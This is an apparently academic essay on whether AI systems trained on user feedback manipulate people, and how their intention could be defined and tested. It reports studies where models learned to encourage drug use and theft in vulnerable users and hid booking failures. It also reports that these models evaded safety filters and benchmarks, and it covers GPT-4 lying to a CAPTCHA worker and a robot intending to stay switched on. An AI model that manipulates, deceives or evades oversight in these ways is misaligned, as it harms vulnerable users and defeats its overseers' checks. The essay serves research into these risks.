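At the first step the user is in some state, which includes mood, tastes and beliefs. The system chooses posts based on that state and receives a reward, such as a click. The posts also change the user's state a little, which affects the reward at the second step. If training counts only the first click, this change does not affect the score. If training adds up the clicks over many steps, the diagram has a path from the first choice of posts, through the user's later state, to later reward. The system then has an instrumental control incentive, which means it can raise its reward by controlling something on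 that path, in this case by choosing early posts that turn the user into someone who clicks more.

In Mara's case, rewarding even a single immediate click creates an incentive of this kind. A reply leads to a thumbs-up by affecting how she feels when she reads it, so the system has an incentive to please her. It would have an incentive to make her dependent on the chatbot only if the reward also counted her later ratings or visits.

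Longer horizons therefore give more room for manipulation. A recommender cannot addict anybody with one post, but it might with many. Carroll and colleagues point out that social media platforms were considering long-term measures of engagement partly to reduce clickbait, a product of short-term rewards, but that the change could encourage slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

A diagram of this kind shows which behaviour would increase reward, but a system with too little training or capacity may never learn that behaviour. Training can also settle on a strategy that is better than all similar strategies but worse than the best one. A system can also behave manipulatively without any incentive, as when it imitates a novel or, very improbably, when an untrained network produces manipulative text by chance.

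Designers can sometimes remove the path by limiting what the system can do to people or by penalising influence. They can also calculate the reward as if the system's outputs had no effect on the user's state. These measures would defeat the purpose of a tutoring program, which is supposed to change its pupils. The diagram is also hard to draw correctly for a real chatbot, because someone must decide, for example, whether to treat a person's beliefs and preferences as separate items.

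### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would act on such an incentive. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play users who rated its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations lasted one or two turns and took place in four settings.

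| Setting | What raised the user's ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
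| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems. A model trained only on advice about risky actions also lied about bookings, so the behaviour could spread to settings where the model had never been rewarded for it.

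In these first experiments, all the users rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would come to value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to encouragement, and the others did not. Each conversation began with notes like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with nearly everybody else.

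Telling the model that someone is gullible might make the targets too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red and to treat those who liked blue responsibly. In another version, the conversations opened identically, and the model could tell the groups apart only by how users responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

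The obvious weakness of the study is that its users followed their prompts. A gameable user with a spending problem, for instance, was instructed to want approval for overspending. The booking tool always failed, and risky actions always turned out well. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion needs only a small minority of real users to give feedback like this, which is plausible. The experiment shows what training can do when such users exist and the model can recognise them, but it cannot show how many there are.

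### What the model wrote in its scratchpad

The researchers also took a model trained in the therapy setting with 10% gameable users and gave it a private scratchpad to reason in before it replied, which it had not had during training. In one example, a restaurant owner called Pedro, three days off methamphetamine, asks whether a small dose would get him through the week at work. When the notes described Pedro as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, it urged him not to take it.

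The traces almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although Pedro's first scratchpad reads like an admission of steering. Some of these justifications got the facts wrong. In a deliberately extreme test, the model wrote in one trace that the user would die without the drug, when according to the notes thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do.

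They are cautious about treating the traces as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer. Another reason for caution is that they prompted the model to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation, so it had to write down some motive whether or not it had one. The reasoning in the traces did change with the description of the user, as the model's replies did.

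### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training. The added data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer.

Those tests often failed to detect the problem anyway. One asks quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes, and another checks whether a model praises an argument more when the user claims to like it. Training on gameable feedback often had no effect on the scores, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. A test that presents an average user will miss behaviour that the model shows only to unusual users.

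The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped false claims of success, which users would have discovered eventually. The model instead learned to steer people away from booking at all, and the filter missed this even though its instructions explained that hiding errors from the user counted as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

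### When it pays to target a small minority

A hypothetical example helps explain the 2% result. Suppose honest replies earn an average reward of 0.6 from all users, while manipulative replies earn 1.0 from the vulnerable 2% and 0.2 from the rest, who find them off-putting. A model that is honest with everyone earns 0.6 on average, and one that manipulates everyone earns 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216. A model that manipulates only the vulnerable users earns the most, 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.608.

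Perfect targeting is therefore the best strategy, though only by 0.008, which a company tracking average satisfaction would hardly notice. But training works on individual conversations, and in a conversation with a vulnerable user the difference is 0.4.

A real model has to rely on imperfect cues, such as how emotional a message sounds. Each vulnerable user it manipulates adds 0.4 to the total, and each ordinary user it manipulates by mistake subtracts 0.4. Since there are 49 times as many ordinary users, targeting raises the average only if the cue is more than 49 times as likely to appear in a vulnerable user as in an ordinary one. A cue found in 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of ordinary users meets this condition and raises the average to about 0.603. If the cue appears in 5% of ordinary users instead, the average falls to about 0.588, below the average for honesty.

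The threshold depends on how common vulnerable users are. If half of all users were vulnerable, any cue more common among them than among the others would be enough. This fits the experiment with identical openings, in which the model was less than four times as likely to behave harmfully with gameable users as with the others. Williams and colleagues expected those proportions to change with the mix of users. Under the invented rewards, acting on such a crude distinction would not increase the reward if only 2% of users were vulnerable.

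The threshold also depends on how much ordinary users mind being manipulated. If manipulative replies earned 0.5 from them instead of 0.2, each mistake would reduce the reward by only 0.1, and the cue would need to be just over 12 times as likely in vulnerable users. Mild flattery can therefore spread on much weaker evidence about the user than encouragement to steal can.

Training a separate model for each person would remove the need for a cue. A vulnerable user's model would receive a reward of 1.0 for manipulation and 0.6 for honesty. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for learning individual preferences because a reward averaged over many people suits few of them and overrides minorities. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation creates a risk of psychological manipulation, but considers it manageable if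 the same safety limits apply to every user. Williams and colleagues expected user-specific models to make the problem worse. By contrast, a model trained on paid raters' feedback usually has no information about individual raters, so it can exploit weaknesses they share but cannot single one out. The safety of Gârbacea's proposal depends largely on whether the common limits can detect subtle manipulation, and the booking experiment gives some reason to doubt that they can.

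### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 happened in a real product that had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

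OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account a few days later, it explained that the update had combined a new reward for thumbs-up clicks with changes to memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's tests of the model's behaviour had also generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

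We would expect this result from the reward route, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it. But the company called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report a test that removed only the thumbs-up signal. It also described a model that had become more flattering in general, with no sign that the model had singled out vulnerable people. As one remedy, the company said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should make a reply like the ones Mara received earn less reward, because she would eventually regret it, but it also lengthens the horizon, which Carroll and colleagues warn about.

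### Ratings and sycophancy in later studies

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations, provides the best evidence on how real users rate such conversations. Only 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, most often through sycophantic validation. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. If manipulable users were that rare, a cue in the invented calculation would have to be 299 times as likely in them as in others, although a person in a crisis does not necessarily reward bad advice.

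In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, users gave above-average ratings to those with a marked potential for distortion. They rated whole conversations, so we don't know how they would have rated a more careful reply at the same point.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether users' apparent preference for bad replies carries over into training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a bad reply, such as one that takes over the user's moral judgement, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Giving it more replies to choose from did not much change the share of bad ones it picked. The preference model did not fully reproduce users' apparent preference, but it did not correct for it either. Choosing among existing replies is a much weaker form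 of optimisation than repeated training, so the result does not rule out a larger effect from training.

Researchers have also begun to measure sycophancy in particular professions. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) studies simulated patients in emergency care, and argues that the responsiveness and empathy that make a model pleasant to use also make it easier to pressure into breaking medical guidelines. *The Company You Keep* (2026), summarising recent experiments, reports that sycophantic systems can inflate people's view of themselves and make them less likely to correct misconceptions. Averages over many users, such as Anthropic's figures for personal guidance, would not reveal a model that treated a small group differently.

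Other experiments have trained models for commercial or political success instead of approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to remain truthful.

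A model can also exploit vulnerable people without having been trained on their feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden business objective and had them advise customers. In one example, an airline customer with extremely tight finances asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without an objective, the model recommended the refund every time. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to accept it. Fourteen of the models pushed the business's preferred option, while the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of its replies. Twelve models used the customer's distress or money troubles to push that option.

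Somebody did intend the sale in these cases, unlike in the experiments with simulated users. But the simplest instruction specified only which option to promote, with no mention of the customer's troubles. On average over the nine open models, that instruction increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for other customers. A business could therefore get manipulation it had not asked for just by setting a sales target.

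### Does reward give a behaviour a purpose?

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model first encouraged a gameable user by accident, because the training method finds new behaviour only through random variation in what the model writes. After many rounds of training, the model encouraged such users systematically because doing so had raised its ratings. This is the main reason to say that the encouragement had a purpose, in roughly Klenk's sense of a function.

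In the favourite-colour experiment, liking red did not make it appropriate to encourage someone's gambling. The model treated users who liked red differently only because they had rewarded it for doing so. If the users who liked blue had been the gameable ones, training would presumably have produced the opposite pattern. Training looks purposeful because it reliably finds whatever behaviour wins approval, and would have found a different behaviour if that had won approval instead.

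But the training process includes the users' ratings and the repeated retraining, and the model it produces may be much simpler than that. Berries are sweet because animals that liked sweet things ate them and spread the seeds. The bush has no aim, and would go on producing sweet berries on an island without animals. The trained model may be similar. If people who liked red began to hate encouragement, the model would probably go on encouraging them until somebody retrained it. Selection by reward explains the model's habit, and the model needs no aim to keep it.

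The version with identical openings is harder to classify because the model had to adjust to each user's responses. That is closer to steering, but a simple rule, such as encouraging people more when they seem to welcome it, would produce the same behaviour. Carroll and colleagues mention a proposal to count a system as an agent if, roughly, it would change its behaviour when the effects of that behaviour changed. The whole cycle of rating and retraining meets this condition, but a released model has to be tested separately.

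Even if a rewarded behaviour has a purpose, it may not be the one that matters to the person harmed. In the therapy setting, training rewarded approval, so the purpose of the encouragement was to win approval, and any drinking or theft was a side effect. In the risky-action setting, higher ratings came after the user had acted, so training selected partly for getting the user to act. Mara's chatbot would resemble the second case only if earlier users had rated it higher after resigning or investing.

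Selection can also produce real aims. Foxes hunt because hunting fed their ancestors, but a fox still wants the hen and looks for another way in when the door is shut. Training might similarly give a language model aims if no fixed phrase or rule worked on everyone and the model had to track its effect on each person. It has little chance to learn this in exchanges of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried exchanges of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

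## How can intention be defined so that it can be tested in an AI system?

Several researchers have tried to define an AI system's intention by what it would do if circumstances changed, much as the fox shows that it wants the hen by trying another way in. Such a definition does not require consciousness, and it could in principle distinguish a chatbot that encouraged Mara for a purpose from one that encouraged her out of habit.

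### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask users about this, but users may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Harm involves a value judgement and depends, as in Mara's case, on what would have happened without the system.

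A definition of manipulation that requires intent is hard to apply, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough. Leaving intent out means that the definition also covers accidents. For example, a system trying out random behaviour during training might once do something covert and harmful that happens to earn reward. Carroll and colleagues consider a definition that counts this as manipulation somewhat too lax.

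An earlier version of their paper, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), offered a compromise. It defined a system as manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly. The abstract of the published version drops this definition and instead describes a space of possible definitions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues object that the "as if" wording has no precise meaning. To make it precise, we need to know how a system with an intention would behave differently from one without.

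### Conditions for intending an outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in terms of an agent's beliefs and values. It represents beliefs as probabilities over causal models, which describe how some variables affect others, and values as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better. Someone who had an epileptic seizure did not intend the seizure, because they had no alternative.

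To intend an outcome, the agent must also have acted in order to affect the relevant variable, which means that some alternative action would have been at least as good if the variable were going to take the same value whatever the agent did. The agent must also have considered the outcome possible and valued it at least as highly as any other outcome it considered possible. For example, suppose a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon operated to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death, because the surgeon valued survival more highly.

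These verdicts depend on which alternative we compare the action with. In one of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. If we compare taking the job with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but if we compare it with taking the other job, he intended only to impress her.

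They also depend on which events the modeller represents as separate variables. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person counts as intending the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, the person counts as intending the death too. Similarly, if a model did not distinguish Mara's investment from her loss, an intention that she invest would count as an intention that she lose her savings.

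Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, works from criminal law instead. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- **Free agency:** it could have chosen a different action.
- **Knowledge:** it is able to observe or infer the result.
- **Foreseeable causality:** by its own estimate, the action can cause the result. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who hits a very distant target still intended to hit it.
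- **Aim:** it wants the result, or it had alternatives that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

An agent also directly intends any step that is necessary for an intended result. Mara's chatbot could meet the knowledge condition, because she might tell it that she had resigned. The causality condition is harder to verify, because many systems learn to act successfully without explicitly predicting the results of their actions.

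Indirect intent, which lawyers also call oblique intent, covers side effects that the agent regards as almost certain but does not want. Ashton's example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He directly intends to collect the money and, as a means, to destroy the plane. He indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if the bomb is unreliable, because their deaths are almost certain if his plan succeeds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not define indirect intent, but Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, suggests how to add it to their framework.

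The second half of the aim condition is very broad. Under it, the bomber seems to have directly intended the deaths as well, because he could have stayed at home, which he knew was less likely to kill anyone. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do, since they cannot observe what a defendant was thinking. For a chatbot, the clause would count almost every foreseen effect as an aim, because the chatbot could nearly always have given a blander reply.

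Indirect intent is narrower. If the chatbot encouraged Mara to win her approval, it indirectly intended her loss only if it regarded the loss as almost certain. New businesses often fail, but failure is not almost certain. A system that knew about the risk and disregarded it would at most have been reckless.

### What if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea. In their simplest definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

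Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect the money. He would still want the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he did not directly intend to destroy it. He could have intended that indirectly, but Ward and colleagues define only direct intent.

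The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off before it finishes. If the beans were going to arrive by themselves, the robot could skip that step, so it intended to get them. For the same reason, it intended to stay switched on.

People often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. No single one of these benefits would be enough to make her give. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it, and for which no smaller set would do. Alice intended every outcome in that set. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but guaranteeing her the newsletter is unnecessary, so she did not intend to receive it.

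The definition must also account for chance. For example, a spy might send signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal does not arrive but a submarine happens to choose the dangerous route anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. The full definition therefore treats outcomes as guaranteed only in particular circumstances, and again uses the smallest set.

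The main condition can be written as an inequality. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π′ be an alternative policy. The agent intended a set of outcomes if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with those outcomes fixed as they would be under π,

and if the inequality fails for any smaller set of outcomes or circumstances. The expectations are the agent's own. Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend this killing, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

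### A recommender with two successful policies

Ward and colleagues apply their definition to a program that recommends videos. A user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5, and the program has access to this preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference. The program scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

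The table gives the average reward for three policies. In the last column, the user can resist addictive content and watches only what matches their preference.

| Policy | Ordinary user | User certain to watch | User immune to addictive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show what the user prefers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Show addictive content | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With an ordinary user, showing what the user prefers and showing addictive content both earn 1, while always showing comedy earns 0.5. If the user were certain to watch, always showing comedy would also earn 1. A program that follows either of the first two policies therefore intends that the user watch. This comparison establishes the intention only for users who prefer drama, since those who prefer comedy would watch comedy anyway. A comparison with a program that always shows drama establishes it for users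 who prefer comedy.

The helpful program and the one that exploits a weakness both intend to get the user to watch, but they do it in different ways. Intention alone therefore does not separate service from manipulation. Similarly, a chatbot might give Mara either sound advice or flattery to win the same thumbs-up.

The result changes if we compare the two better policies. Showing what the user prefers already earns 1 without any guarantee. The program's intention that the user watch therefore explains why it shows addictive content instead of endless comedy, but not why it shows addictive content instead of what the user prefers. Its reward gives it no reason to choose one over the other, so the choice might depend on which policy it learned first.

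Suppose a program has been showing addictive content and is then given a user who is immune to it. If the program switches to what this user prefers, this is evidence that it was steering earlier users, showing them addictive content because that got them to watch. If it keeps showing addictive content even though this doesn't get the user to watch, it was showing that content out of habit.

A program that already showed people what they preferred would not need to change for an immune user, even if it was indifferent to their preferences. If a user watched only addictive content, a program that always maximised its reward would switch to showing that. Klenk considers this indifference characteristic of manipulation. By contrast, if the program earned its reward only when the video matched the user's preference, always showing comedy would still earn 0.5 even if the user were certain to watch.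 The program would therefore have a reason to match people's tastes even when their attention was guaranteed.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

The calculation for the recommender required knowing its reward and its beliefs about users. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that requires neither. Roughly, if an agent changes its policy when an observer guarantees an outcome, it intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every change to its environment, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when this gives it strictly more utility. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

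Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In earlier experiments, researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in front of it, the program ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, changed its route to collect the coin. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second program intended to get the coin and the first did not.

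Ward and colleagues then tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

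The evidence is weak, because a first-aid leaflet with separate entries for the two situations would pass the same test. The ambulance changes the right advice, so any system that gives appropriate advice will change its answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can count as having intentions under the behavioural definition.

In their next example, which includes a useful control, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. In another version, they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user did. This behaviour looks much more like pursuing an outcome,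 although the researchers had supplied the goal and present only one conversation for each condition.

They also report a case in which the definition may give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped when the user already knew. But naming the explosive may have made the model recognise what it was translating, just as Louis might have braked if he had recognised his uncle. Or the model may have understood the text all along, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

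A test of Mara's chatbot could fail in the same way. If she told it she had already invested, it might stop encouraging her because it had achieved its goal, or because people who have already invested need different advice.

Under the behavioural definition, the company's whole cycle of rating and retraining can intend approval, because encouraging replies would no longer get better ratings than others if every reply were certain to get a thumbs-up.

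### Measuring the strength of the evidence

Testing whether a system guaranteed an outcome gives a yes or no answer, but evidence of intention comes in degrees. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) measures how close a system came to doing everything it could to bring about an event.

Their method uses three probabilities. P is the probability that the event happens given the system's actual policy. Pmax and Pmin are its probabilities under the policies most and least likely to bring it about. The difference Pmax − Pmin is the scope of agency, which measures how much influence the system had. The intention quotient is

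(P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin).

The quotient is 1 for a system that makes the event as likely as it can, and 0 for one that makes the event as unlikely as it can. Both measures are averages over the moments leading up to the event, and the quotient gives more weight to moments when the system had more influence.

The researchers simulated a car hitting a pedestrian at a crosswalk, on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the scope of agency was at least 0.5. The car's quotient was 0.73, and its scope of agency was only 0.18 because by then it could do little to avoid the pedestrian. The result was therefore inconclusive.

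They then varied the scenario, changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.50, which was enough to count as evidence of intention. They also compared three driving programs, whose quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. They found evidence of intention in the program with the highest quotient and evidence against it in the one with the lowest. The result for the other program was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

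Suppose we could do this for Mara and found that her chance of investing was 60% with the replies most likely to make her invest, 20% with the least likely, and 50% with the actual replies. The quotient would be 0.75, just enough to suggest intention. But the scope of agency would be only 0.4, too low for a verdict by the standards used for the car. Chatbots may often have limited influence over large decisions, since their users have friends, families and views of their own.

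A system can have a high quotient for an event it did not want. Bob's fire makes the destruction of Alice's car as likely as it could be, so his quotient for the car is 1, the same as for the insurance money. To test whether he wanted the car destroyed, an investigator would need scenarios in which he could get the money without destroying it, such as one in which the car is parked down the street. Similarly, a chatbot that wanted only Mara's approval could have a high quotient for her investment, because in her case the approval and the investment occurred together.

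Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, claims only that the method gives evidence of intention, since a system acting at random could produce a high quotient by chance. A system with an intention may also score below 1 because its training stopped early, it was balancing several goals or it had learned in a slightly different environment. The method also requires an accurate model of the environment, which engineers can build for a small stretch of road but nobody has for two weeks of Mara's life.

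### Unknown goals and inconsistent behaviour

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions require a utility function, and a chatbot has none that we can read. The reward used in training is a poor substitute because a system can learn to pursue something else. The first CoinRun program was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the end of the level. Similarly, a chatbot that developers rewarded for winning people's approval may have learned to agree with them, or to sound warm, whether or not they approve.

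The behavioural definition and the intention quotient avoid this problem by starting from an outcome the system is suspected of pursuing. An investigator can ask whether Mara's chatbot pursued her investment without knowing what else it pursued. But the investigator has to think of the right outcome, and testing every possible set of outcomes is infeasible, as Ward and colleagues concede in the case of CoinRun.

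A chatbot may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, or change its answer because of a trivial change in wording. In their demonstrations, Ward and colleagues counted a reply as different only if its meaning had changed. It would be better to compare how often each kind of reply occurs. Suppose a chatbot encouraged users like Mara in 80% of its replies while they were undecided, and in 30% once they had committed themselves. If irrelevant additions to the conversation left the figure near 80%, the drop would be fairly good evidence that the users' decision affected the chatbot's behaviour, though it would not show why.

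People who intend to save money sometimes buy things they don't need, so some inconsistency is compatible with having an intention. But if small changes of wording repeatedly reversed what a system seemed to be pursuing, there would be little reason to attribute an intention to it, because doing so would not help anyone predict what it would do next.

### Do language models have intentions at all?

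A system's behaviour may fit a definition of intention without coming from an intention. Carroll and colleagues avoid the issue by saying that their use of "intent" implies nothing about whether a system has a mind or moral status. That is reasonable for engineers who want to predict what a system will do. But philosophers who think that manipulation requires an intention, such as Renzo, presumably mean an actual intention.

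According to interpretationism, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, for a system to have beliefs, desires and intentions is, roughly, just for its behaviour to be well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. People meet this condition, unlike apples. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that interpretationists have some evidence that language models meet it too, from cases in which a model introduces a new name for something new. They think that beliefs and intentions explain such cases more easily than the details of the model's implementation do. Those details could also explain the behaviour, but the details of a person's brain could explain what that person does, and we do not conclude that people have no intentions.

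They also discuss a rival view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are cultural technologies, like printing presses, and that even their new sentences may inherit their meaning from text that people wrote. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly explains how a system's output can be meaningful by appealing to the intentions behind the system's design. On such views, the encouragement Mara received came from the people who wrote the model's training text or from those who built the model, much as the flattery in a greeting card comes from its writer and publisher.

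This comparison suits the reflection history, but it is less convincing for a system that adjusts its replies according to their effect on the user. If a released model changed its approach to Mara whenever she became less likely to invest, it would be behaving less like a printing press and more like a publisher, who changes what gets printed when readers lose interest. Bibliotechnism could still be right about where the model's words get their meaning.

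Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that having beliefs and desires requires internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They leave open whether language models have such dispositions. GPT-4's pursuit of the word "banana" was a disposition to act, but it lasted only one short conversation and depended on an instruction.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that models may have something like intentions in a limited sense, because they can form sub-goals while pursuing a goal they were given. It discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make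 up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment. The goal came from the testers' prompt, but the plan to deceive the worker emerged during the task. A company's instruction to sell a product could lead to similar sub-goals, as when the models studied by Jiang and colleagues used customers' money troubles to sell them a voucher.

Interpretationism allows us to attribute an intention to a system only when doing so explains its behaviour better than simpler explanations do. We therefore shouldn't say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, because a simpler explanation works at least as well. The rule "agree with whatever the user seems to favour" explains Mara's transcript about as well as an intention to make her invest does, so even an interpretationist should not attribute that intention to the chatbot from the transcript alone. The intention would become the better explanation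 if the chatbot tried new approaches when she began to have doubts, and stopped once she had invested. People who think that an intention must be an internal state would also need evidence that the model represented her decision and that this representation influenced its replies.

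## What do language models represent about the people they talk to?

A chatbot can adapt to someone only by using information about that person. Some of this information is in the conversation, but a model may also infer things the user never wrote. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model may infer that the user is French and give the rate for the euro. A language model's user model is the information about the user in its activations. Mara's chatbot might have had information about her excitement, her trust in its advice or her wish for someone to approve of her plan.

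Asking a chatbot what it has inferred about its user does not work well. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that language models are highly unreliable at describing how they arrived at an answer. Researchers therefore examine the models' internal activations.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS has 24 layers, and each list has 2,880 numbers. A linear probe is a formula for reading one property, such as the user's gender, from one of these lists.

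To train a probe for gender, researchers collect conversations and label each one with the user's gender. They run the model on the conversations and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token. An algorithm then chooses a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum tends to be high for men and low for women. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's score is w·h + b, and the probability it gives for "male" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The researchers then test the probe on conversations not used in training, and usually repeat the procedure at other layers.

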